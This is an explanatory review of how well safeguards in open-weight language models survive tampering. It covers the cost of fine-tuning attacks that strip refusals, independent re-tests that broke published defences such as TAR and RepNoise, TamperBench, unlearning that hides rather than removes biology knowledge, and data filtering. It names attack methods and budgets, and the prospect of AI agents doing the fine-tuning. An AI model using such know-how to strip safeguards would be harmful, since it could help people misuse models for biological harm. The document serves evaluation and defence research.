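O'Brien and colleagues' attack ran for 10,000 steps, far more than the few dozen that most safeguards survive, but would cost about $203 at AWS's prices. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the H200 at $5.97 an hour in many regions. AWS set that price in July 2026, in its second increase of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), a vendor's comparison of suppliers, lists on-demand H200 prices from $3.82 to $10.60 an hour, so the same attack could cost between $130 and $360.

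That is the price of one successful attempt by someone who already has the text and knows what to do. An attacker who had to try 40 versions at full length would spend about $8,000. For hosted models, Clymer and colleagues had in mind a lone amateur with less than $30,000. That person could easily afford this, but would also have to pay for a laboratory.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumes a much richer attacker, with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker lacks only the ability to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. A million dollars is nearly 5,000 times the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

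The ratio exaggerates the difference between the two studies. OpenAI's model was much larger, so each step cost more, and the seven-figure sum is what the attacker could afford, not what OpenAI spent. The studies' aims also differed. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know how long a particular safeguard would last, while OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous anyone could make the model, with or without safeguards. OpenAI's aim calls for a generous budget, because if a rich and expert attacker fails, a poorer one using the same methods should fail too, whereas a failure on a small budget is no evidence about anyone with more to spend. But once an attacker has broken a safeguard for $200, there is little point in testing whether a million dollars would also be enough.

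The attack budget has a sensible upper limit. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no attacker would spend a large fraction of what the model cost to train, because at that point the attacker could train a new model without safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. If each token cost the same in training as in the attack, training such a model from scratch would cost roughly $366,000. Spending $1 million or more to attack it would therefore make no sense, though the same sum is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. A rational attacker also wouldn't spend more on breaking a safeguard than it would cost to get the same help from another open-weight model without safeguards.

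The developer has to choose a budget between these limits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends testing a "reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could feasibly modify an open-weight model. This is good advice, but the developer still has to decide what is reasonable. Reporting the model's score on hazardous capabilities at several budgets, from a few dollars upwards, would at least let readers choose the budget they think a likely attacker would have.

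### Claims that did not last

In 2024, several groups announced defences that were supposed to survive changes to a model's parameters. The best known is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced. TAR first suppresses a model's hazardous knowledge. It then repeatedly simulates short fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the parameters so that the attacks stop working, while further training on harmless text is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

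TAR appeared to be much more resistant to attack than four rival methods. Without any defence, the model answered 70.5% of the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark correctly. TAR reduced this to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy averaged only 35.2% across 26 different attacks. The rival methods averaged between 61% and 66%.

But an average is the wrong figure, because attackers can keep whichever attempt works best. If 25 attacks left a model at 28% and one brought it back to 70%, the average would be just under 30% even though the safeguard had been broken. Tamirisa and colleagues also published the result of each attack, and they acknowledged that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those used in its training. They thought later work could easily fix this.

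Within months, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), mostly at Princeton and Google, independently tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise. TAR's developers had claimed in an early version of their paper that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that both claims depended on small details of the tests.

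The re-test of RepNoise is the clearest example. Qi and colleagues used the developers' own model, software, data and scoring. The original software always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues randomised the order and ran the attack five times, some runs broke the defence. Other small changes, such as using a different program for the same training or slightly rewording the test questions, also made the defences look much weaker. The researchers mostly used kinds of attack that the developers had said their methods could withstand.

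The current version of the TAR paper makes a more modest claim of resistance to "hundreds of steps", and most of its attacks run for 500. At the price per step implied by O'Brien and colleagues' attack, 500 steps on a model of similar size would cost about $10.

Some independent tests of TAR have had more favorable results, but they suggest that it makes a model resist misuse partly by damaging the model's general abilities. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried nine fine-tuning attacks of at most 16 steps on the TAR model, and only one raised the biology score by more than ten percentage points. However, the model scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original, and often couldn't write fluently. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported a loss of about ten points in general knowledge.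 On a harder test, Hossain and colleagues measured a drop from about 45% to 18%, partly because the model no longer gave its answers in the requested format.

A 2026 review by Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by other people, the best defence added after pretraining lasted only several hundred steps, and most failed within dozens. Models trained on filtered data have resisted 10,000 steps, but that far higher figure comes from the team that built the filter.

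The developers were not necessarily dishonest. They chose a set of attacks, improved their method until it withstood them, and reported the result. This is a natural way to work, but it almost guarantees that the method will look more robust than it is. Qi and colleagues recommend limiting each claim to a stated kind of attacker, as the makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks.

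### Searching for the worst case

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, systematically varies the attacker's choices. It includes nine kinds of tampering. Six train the model on harmful material, two train it on harmless material, and one alters the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. For each combination of model and attack, software tries 40 settings and keeps the one that does the most damage. Across 21 models, this comes to 7,560 attempts.

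The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and five of them were versions of the same Llama model with published defences, including TAR. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and TAR lowered the worst-case score by only 0.12. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.86 and 0.93 with only 64 harmful examples, so size alone evidently does not protect a model from such attacks.

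Attackers would not need much luck in choosing a method either. The undefended 7- and 8-billion-parameter models averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across all the harmful kinds of tampering, nearly as high as their worst cases. These averages assume that the attacker tries 40 settings for the chosen method, so the search is part of the attack budget. An evaluator who makes only one attempt is testing against a much weaker attacker.

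An attempt counted only if the tampered model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the search can select attacks that make a model look dangerous but badly damage its abilities. When the software maximised harmfulness alone, one kind of attack cut Qwen3-8B's general score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may agree to every request and sound convincing, but its instructions would probably be useless.

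The limit is a matter of judgement. Allowing a 20% loss instead of 10% raised the harmfulness scores further, especially for two of the small Qwen models. An attacker who wants help with virology doesn't care whether the model can still do algebra, so an attack that ruined the model's mathematics but spared its biology would exceed the limit and still succeed. In most cases, the general score fell together with scores for mathematics, programming and conversation, which supports using it as a stand-in for them. For a biorisk evaluation, though, a test of harmless biology would be a better check of the capability an attacker could still use.

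TamperBench also measures a model's willingness to answer harmful requests more than the danger of its answers. Its harmfulness score depends on whether an answer complies, how specific it is and how convincing it sounds, and the requests are not limited to biology. A score of 0.9 therefore shows that the model has stopped refusing, but doesn't show that its answers would help anyone. The published results leave out models that are safe because they lack the relevant knowledge.

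Even nine kinds of tampering do not cover everything an attacker can do with a downloaded model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that users running a model on their own machines may not need to change its parameters, and that tests should also include methods that take fewer resources.

### Why harmless fine-tuning belongs in the test

One reason to include training on harmless text in a test of attacks is that people do it all the time. A hospital might fine-tune an open-weight model on its own documents, without intending to remove its safeguards, and then give the result to its staff or publish it. Earlier studies had found that such training can accidentally weaken refusals, and TamperBench found the same. On average, the two harmless kinds of tampering brought the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85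 for the harmful kinds. Accidental damage is therefore a smaller problem, but it affects people who never meant to cause it.

The other reason is that someone who can undo a safeguard with harmless text needs no hazardous training text or knowledge of biology, the only requirements that might have been hard to meet. O'Brien and colleagues, who call this attack exceptionally cheap, trained their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles for as long as they had trained them on harmful text. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, quickly stopped working, but the models with filtered training data did no better on the biology questions than before.

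Attacks that use fine-tuning on harmless data also matter for some hosted models. Developers who let customers fine-tune a model through a controlled interface usually screen the training data for dangerous content, but screening can't stop these attacks because their data contains none.

### What tampering can reveal about hosted models

Tampering tests may be useful even for a hosted model whose users can't change its parameters, because the developer can change them and may learn something about attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, so Che and colleagues investigated whether tampering could give a more cautious estimate. They compare this with engineering, where a building has to bear several times its expected load.

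The researchers started with one Llama model with 8 billion parameters and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology, saving several versions along the way. Adding one published TAR model gave them 65 models. They then attacked each model in 11 ways, five that used only prompts and six that altered the model, and recorded how far its score on the biology questions rose. They used the prompt-based attacks as a proxy for unknown future attacks.

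Vulnerability to four kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, helped predict vulnerability to prompt-based attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could recover, because the better of two such fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt-based attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

The UK's AI Security Institute then contributed a private attack that most of the team had not seen, which made for a fairer test of prediction. The results were weaker but still positive. Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

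A developer can therefore use a short tampering test as a warning. If a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, the model still contains it, and some future prompt may bring it back too. Such tests also take little computing. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and they needed less computing than the best automated searches for prompts. For every unlearning method that left the model usable, at least one of these attacks recovered more than 30 percentage points.

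The estimate can be far too cautious, though. After the most successful unlearning method, the model scored 26% on the biology questions. The best prompt-based attack raised this to only 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A developer who relied on the 66% figure would conclude that the method had achieved almost nothing, even though it had held up well against the prompt-based attacks tested, the only kind an ordinary user could have tried. It is also possible that a better prompt exists and nobody has found it, and the study can't show which explanation is right. Five exceptions out of 65 are also too many for fine-tuning to count as a strict upper limit.

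All 65 models also descend from the same small Llama model. When Che and colleagues repeated the work with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show reliably whether success with one predicted success with the other. These tests cover only the model, while a user of a hosted system also has to get past its filters. Tampering tests are most useful to a developer who wants to know how much protection would remain if the filters failed.

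### Does skill still protect anyone?

A long attack takes $200 of computing, so cost is not much of an obstacle. Defenders of open-weight safeguards can reply that the main obstacle is expertise, because fine-tuning a model without ruining it takes experience that someone capable of growing a virus may not have.

The objection to this reply is that AI agents are learning to do the fine-tuning. Leading developers are trying to build models that can do AI research, and fine-tuning is among the most routine parts of it. Agents can already rebuild specialised biological AI tools from published papers, which is harder than running a standard training program. A hosted agent might refuse to help remove a safeguard, but most of the work looks the same as ordinary fine-tuning, and open-weight agents are only some months behind hosted ones. If an agent can do the engineering, an attacker needs only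 the data and the money to rent computing hardware, and a safeguard that relied on the attacker's lack of skill stops working even if the model hasn't changed.

This objection is strong. Evaluators can no longer safely assume that an attacker with little money also has little skill, so they should by default give simulated attackers expert help, either from people or from a capable agent, even when the computing budget is small. No published study has yet measured how well a novice with an agent can remove a safeguard, so doing so may be harder than the objection implies.

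The best answer to the objection is that a safeguard can be worth having even if it stops only some people. Qi and colleagues criticise the defences they broke, but accept that these may still make an attack harder in some cases. Some would-be attackers are impulsive, disorganised or short of money, and might give up if faced with an extra week of work that could fail. Each extra task also makes them more likely to make a mistake or attract attention.

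That argument is convincing for casual misuse but much weaker for the attackers who most worry biosecurity specialists. A group that can pay for a laboratory, equipment and materials won't abandon its project over a few hundred dollars, or probably over $10,000. A safeguard would deter such a group only if removing it cost far more than independent tests have shown for any defence.

An attack on an open-weight model can also become cheaper after release, when the developer can no longer recall the model or strengthen it. Processor rental prices rose in 2026, but processors may become cheaper, and better training methods can reduce the amount of computing an attack needs. If the cost of a given attack halved every year, a safeguard that took $10,000 to remove at release would take $1,250 three years later. The testing budget therefore has to account for attackers several years after release,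 who will probably have better agents and get more for their money than the first attackers.

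## Has the knowledge been removed or only hidden?

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, but a low score on a biology test can't show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. If fine-tuning later restores the ability, the knowledge may have been in the parameters all along, and the attacker only had to uncover it. If the knowledge had been removed, the attacker had to find the material and teach it to the model again, which is harder.

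### What it means to remove a fact

Deeb and Roger define removal with a short equation:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer to a question, treated as something that could have turned out differently. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948, which is correct, or in 1949. θ (theta) is the model's parameters after its original training. They depend on Y because, if the organisation had begun in 1949, the model would have been trained on different text and ended up with slightly different parameters. U is the unlearning procedure, so U(θ) is the parameters after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely years, it ranges from zero to one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer.

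If the mutual information is zero, someone with a complete copy of the unlearned parameters and unlimited skill could still only guess the year. This is a much stricter requirement than having the model answer wrongly. A model that always answers 1949 gets the question wrong every time, but anyone who knows that its answer is always wrong can work out the right year, so the parameters still hold the full bit. For the same reason, a multiple-choice score far below chance is a bad sign, because a model can hardly avoid the right answers so consistently without some information about them.

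The definition makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It also covers only one fact at a time. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour or body of knowledge that the examples illustrate. Biosecurity needs unlearning, because no developer can list every dangerous fact, so the removal has to extend beyond the examples used to achieve it.

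### Testing by retraining

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real large model, because that would require training copies of it in worlds where history went differently. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment instead. They choose a set of facts that the model knows, apply the unlearning method to all of them, and divide them at random into two parts. They then retrain the unlearned model on one part and test it on the other.

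If an unlearning method has only taught a model to withhold answers on a whole subject, training it to answer some questions on that subject should undo the habit, and the model should start answering the others too. If the knowledge is gone, the training shouldn't help with the other questions, because the facts it covers give no hint about them. The score on the questions left out of training therefore indicates how much knowledge the unlearning left behind.

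This test depends on the facts being independent. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used questions about fictional writers who were invented after the language model's release, so the model could not have been hiding knowledge of them. Training the model on some of the questions still raised its accuracy on the others significantly, evidently because the questions shared patterns it could exploit. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have mistaken it for recovered knowledge. Deeb and Roger's own invented facts, a list of birthdays, passed this check with almost no rise in accuracy.

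An older way to test unlearning is to train the model on the forgotten facts themselves and count the steps until it knows them again. This test has no baseline, so if a model recovers in 100 steps, it may have still held the knowledge, or the facts may be quick to learn from scratch. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that the count varied several-fold with the attacker's training settings, and that a developer can change it without altering the model's outputs. In the paper's tests, models treated with every earlier unlearning method eventually scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio again. A model trained on filtered data also reached that score, though it presumably had much less hidden knowledge to recover, so some of the improvement comes from learning the material during retraining.

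### What Deeb and Roger found

Three of the four sets of facts came from ordinary pretraining. They covered the dates of twentieth-century events, general exam knowledge, and the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity with most of the overlap taken out. The researchers first had to teach the model the fourth set, the list of invented birthdays, by fine-tuning. Each test used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for measuring the result.

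The researchers tried three unlearning methods, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Gradient difference trains the model to assign lower probability to the unwanted text, while training it normally on text it should keep. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text and is meant to leave it unchanged on other text. The last method trains the model on every wrong answer to each question. It seems unlikely to remove knowledge in the strict sense, because the right answer is the only one left out of the training.

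Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Gradient difference and RMU lowered the scores on the unwanted facts considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered them less. For all three methods, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on all three sets of facts learned in pretraining.

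Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the other material fell to 25%, no better than guessing, retraining brought back most of the historical dates. So the need to preserve the model's other knowledge doesn't explain why RMU failed to remove the dates.

A more serious objection, from Feng and colleagues, is that the result of such a test can depend on the format of the answers. In their experiments, retrained models regained their original accuracy on WMDP-Bio when they only had to choose a letter, but some of the models recovered much less when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers. Deeb and Roger retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so their figures may overstate how much a model could explain in its own words. Still, a model has to get the information from somewhere to pick the right year out of four, and a list of years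 offers few of the clues that make WMDP questions easy to guess.

### How to read the recovery rate

The 88% is a recovery rate, which Deeb and Roger define as follows:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Both accuracies are measured on the facts left out of the retraining. The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format may help it too. For example, if the unlearned model scores 58% after retraining and the original scores 64%, the recovery rate is 58 ÷ 64, or about 0.91.

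A perfect unlearning method would have a recovery rate of about 0.39, because the questions have four options and a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right (25 ÷ 64 = 0.39). The useful part of the scale therefore runs from 0.39 to 1. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives a clearer figure. After retraining, the unlearned model is 33 points above chance, compared with 39 for the original, so retraining has recovered about 85% of the knowledge that the test can detect.

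The same correction makes little difference to the main finding. If the original model scores 64%, a recovery rate of 0.88 means an accuracy of about 56%, which is still 80% of the way from the score expected from guessing to the original score.

A high recovery rate on independent facts is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it has gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not release the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a model of this kind. They taught it the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers (the successive stages of its calculation). They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, while training the model to keep others from the same list. The knowledge must still have been there, because the unlearning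 did not change the layers that held it. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%. The test can therefore detect some fairly selective hiding, though the researchers aren't sure how far this applies to models that weren't built for the purpose.

### Questions, prompts and probes

Retraining takes a lot of work because the evaluator has to try many settings, so most studies of unlearning use simpler methods. The simplest is to ask the model directly, which shows little beyond what an ordinary user would get. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examined a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. The model did well on its developers' own measure, but other ways of questioning it drew out more knowledge of Harry Potter.

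After unlearning, a model's direct score can be close to chance partly because the model often fails to give a usable answer, so a low score doesn't by itself show nearly complete forgetting. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio. A model treated with RMU scored about 30%, against 66.5% for the original. Only 40% of its replies were in the requested format, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers counted each of the other replies as a guess worth 25%.

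Evaluators can also reword the questions. Jang and colleagues found that one kind of rewording brought the score of a model treated with another method, ELM, back up from about 30% to 57.3%, so most of the knowledge must have survived. No rewording they tried had a comparable effect on models treated with the other seven methods.

A long prompt can also give the model information. Feng and colleagues looked at an earlier study in which a computer search had found a 100-token prompt that raised an unlearned model's WMDP-Bio score to nearly 55%. They calculate that specifying that many correct answers would take about 1,430 bits and that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500, so the prompt could in principle have supplied the answers. However, the search had used fewer than ten of the questions, so it seems unlikely that the prompt contained all the other answers. The result of Feng and colleagues'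 own run is more telling. A similar prompt raised the score to 53.9% when the model chose letters but only to 26.3% when it wrote its answers out, so the prompt may have made the model better at multiple choice without making it more knowledgeable.

Researchers can use a linear probe to check for knowledge in a model's internal activity instead of its replies. This activity is the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a question. The probe is a very simple program that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the totals to pick an answer. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on questions whose answers they know. If the probe then does well on new questions, the information must be present in the activity, even if the model never writes it down.

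A linear probe can fail for at least two reasons other than removal. The information may be in the activity in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out, or it may be in the parameters but never reach the activity because unlearning has disrupted the steps that normally retrieve it. RMU is the standard example. Jang and colleagues found nothing useful when they probed a model treated with it, and they describe the method as robust removal. But Deeb and Roger had already recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining the RMU model that the method's developers released.

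In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a stronger probe that writes out an answer instead of choosing from a list. In one test on news articles, where the correct answer was 2005, three unlearned models replied 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes reading a layer shortly before the output produced 2005 for all three. On WMDP-Bio, the new probe recovered hazardous content from models treated with each of the four methods tested, including RMU, although earlier linear probes had suggested that RMU removed it.

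The researchers also prove that, in theory, a model can encode a fact internally without its output revealing anything about it. A model's last step turns its internal activity into probabilities for the next word, and those probabilities can be unaffected by one particular direction in the activity, even if that direction clearly encodes the fact. Their probe is imperfect evidence, though, because it trains on four fifths of the forgotten material and could learn something from it. For example, in their set of 400 questions about 20 invented authors, the same author could appear in both the training and the test questions.

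### Why invented facts flatter unlearning

For the invented birthdays, only RMU still had a high recovery rate after retraining. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers both had recovery rates below 35%, which is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger nearly missed this because an early version of their birthday list accidentally gave some people two birthdays. With that list, retraining recovered the information. They noticed the mistake when a reviewer asked about duplicate names, and after they corrected it, retraining no longer recovered the information.

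The likely explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model only shallowly, so unlearning can undo the change. As Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, knowledge added by fine-tuning can be removed perfectly, with no other loss, by restoring the parameters from before the fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining has no such earlier version to restore, and it is mixed up with everything else the model learned. Under certain assumptions, the researchers prove that removing it must damage other knowledge.

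They also compared the two kinds of knowledge in models that handle both images and text, using real and invented faces and landmarks. Accuracy on the invented ones collapsed during the first pass through the unlearning data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. The two kinds of knowledge also behave differently in text-only research. In *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), basic unlearning methods did better on fine-tuned facts, while techniques designed for correcting individual facts did better on pretrained ones. The survey *SoK* (2025) also describes fine-tuned knowledge as separate from pretrained knowledge and easier to control.

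A language model's knowledge of dangerous biology comes mostly from pretraining, so a test that uses only invented facts will probably make an unlearning method look better than it is. But evaluators can be sure that facts are independent of one another only if the facts are invented. It is sensible to use both kinds and give more weight to facts learned in pretraining, as Deeb and Roger recommend.

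### Do newer methods remove more?

Later research has helped explain why the older methods hide knowledge. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), Yang, Kim and colleagues measured how much each small unit in a model pushes towards or away from an unwanted answer. Unlearning left most of the push towards the answer in place and added new pushes against it. Further training can weaken the new pushes, and the answer comes back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that later training on unrelated material moved a model's parameters back along the path that unlearning had taken.

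Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, think older unlearning methods target knowledge too broadly. When they had a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, the same change worked 84% as strongly against its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Most of the change affected what the two facts share, such as the idea of a capital. An attacker who retrains the model on any related facts repairs that shared part, and the model can then recall the supposedly forgotten fact.

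Their remedy, CIR, filters out the patterns common to many texts before each change to the model, so the change mainly affects what is specific to the unwanted fact. They also stop the unlearning as soon as the model's prediction error on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%. In their experiments, forgetting achieved before that point survived retraining, but later forgetting usually didn't.

Sondej and Yang argue that this explains the poor results of 2024, when Deeb and Roger allowed a 5% loss. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because Deeb and Roger's applied to accuracy on questions. A strict limit wouldn't have made the older methods effective, since they lowered accuracy on the unwanted facts by at most one percentage point when Sondej and Yang held them to 0.1%.

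Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that unlearning mostly changes the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which many texts share, and that retraining often reverses over 90% of those changes. Their addition, minor component unlearning (MCU), steers the changes towards weaker patterns that are harder to restore by retraining. They tested it on the biology questions using Deeb and Roger's split. "MLP Breaking" in the table is Sondej and Yang's basic method, which disrupts the parts of the model thought to store most facts. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

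| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after retraining | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0 | not tested | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

Before retraining, all four methods look about equally good, which is a fair illustration of how little a direct score can tell a developer. Afterwards, the best combination stays within two points of guessing and has cost the model almost none of its general knowledge. Dividing 26.4 by 64 gives 0.41, which sounds as if two fifths of the knowledge had survived. After subtracting chance, it is about 4%. (This isn't exactly Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, since Xiao and colleagues report no retrained score for the original model.)

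This is much better than anything available in 2024, and on this test it looks like removal, but the test is small. Sondej and Yang reported their biology results on 112 questions, chosen partly because the answers were short, and retrained the model on 80% of them. The remaining 22 or so are too few to measure the outcome precisely. Xiao and colleagues filtered their questions the same way, and their result also depends on a setting that controls how many strong patterns the method avoids. Accuracy after retraining was between 24% and 26% at most values of this setting, but 37% at the lowest.

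The unlearning material was also very close to the test. For each question, Sondej and Yang wrote three short sentences restating the fact it tests, and had the model unlearn those. This shows that a developer can remove the facts it has listed, but not that related, unlisted facts are gone too, which is the difference between untraining and unlearning. Sondej and Yang say that real protection would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Biologists would have to write them all down, and the collection would be dangerous to publish.

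Other new methods have made smaller gains. Yang and colleagues penalised the growth of the suppressing pushes they had found. Retraining a small Llama model on some forgotten facts about celebrities raised its accuracy on other forgotten facts from zero to as much as 75% with older methods, but to less than 15% with theirs. One older method kept accuracy under 19% on that model but let it reach 48% on a second. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model to defeat their own probe. After a short retraining, its score on facts from news stories still rose from 40 to 45, compared with about 50 or more for the older methods. They didn't test their method on biology.

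So far, the encouraging figures come from the people who developed the methods, and similar earlier claims have often failed when others tested them. Xiao and colleagues warn that they mainly tested retraining and that other ways of recovering knowledge might succeed. They advise developers to add independent audits, access controls and monitoring. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports the conclusion that the more widely used methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does.

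### When hiding may be enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety doesn't strictly require removing the knowledge. People who can't fine-tune a hosted model can only prompt it, so knowledge that no prompt can reach does no harm. Hiding knowledge can also leave the rest of the model's biology knowledge largely intact. For a hosted model, it can be a reasonable extra layer of protection behind the filters.

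When knowledge is only hidden, it is difficult to be sure that no prompt can reach it. Deeb and Roger prefer to aim for removal because people tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks. They again cite RMU, which withstood many automated attacks before human testers got past it with prompts they wrote themselves. Developers that rely on hiding should therefore test it like any other safeguard and assume that anyone who steals the model's parameters will also get the knowledge.

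Whether hiding knowledge in an open-weight model is enough depends on whom the developer hopes to stop. Rosati and colleagues distinguish preventing accidental misuse from protecting against people who intend harm. Hidden knowledge may be acceptable for preventing accidental misuse, because most users have no reason to look for it, as long as the developer has checked that harmless fine-tuning doesn't bring it back. But a developer should treat hidden knowledge as fully available to anyone who wants it.

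## Does leaving dangerous data out of training protect an open-weight model?

Unlearning has mostly hidden knowledge rather than removing it. Data filtering avoids that problem, because a model that never saw the hazardous material has nothing for an attacker to uncover. In the largest public test on language models, filtering withstood far more fine-tuning than defences that developers add afterwards. In tests on models of genes and proteins, fine-tuning on public data undid much of the effect of filtering for about a hundred dollars or less.

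### Filtering a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the full collection of text and the others on filtered versions. They kept everything else the same, so differences between the models most likely come from the removed documents. Few researchers outside the large companies can afford this kind of experiment. Several AI companies had said that they filter their training data, but none had published exactly how much they removed or what difference it made.

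The collection held more than 400 million documents, so the filter had to use little computing per document. A program searched each document for about 6,000 technical terms that seldom appear outside the relevant parts of biology. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strict filter removed all the others, which were 8.4% of the documents for the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% for a shorter final stage with more specialised text. The lenient filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored nearly half of them. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

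The filtered models scored close to chance on the stricter version of the biology test, which presents only one answer at a time, and somewhat above chance on the multiple-choice questions.

The unfiltered model didn't know much either. It scored 36% on the stricter test, so the filter had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out. A leading model might learn more from the hazardous documents that the filter misses. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

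The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge, although the strict filter lowered the general-knowledge score slightly. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues, because the strict filter discarded plenty of harmless text. They concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little text than too much.

That conclusion may understate what biologists lose. The researchers measured harmless biology with school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with the hazardous ones. Virologists would notice the missing knowledge most, and these tests can't show how much is missing.

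### What fine-tuning could and could not restore

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, the strongest defence of its kind in earlier tests. Circuit breaking adds a small set of parameters to a finished model and trains them so that the model's internal activity no longer resembles the original on hazardous text but stays the same on harmless text. The hazardous knowledge may still be in the original parameters, but the model can't use it properly.

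Before any tampering, the two defences looked about equally good. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave lower scores when the answers were presented one at a time. Filtering resisted fine-tuning better. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but not filtering, and a little training on biology papers also brought the circuit-broken model back to the level of the unfiltered one. The filtered models improved with training on the biology papers, but after 10,000 steps they still scored below the unfiltered model.

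The encyclopedia result is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because general training can disturb a mechanism that hides knowledge but can't supply facts that the articles don't contain.

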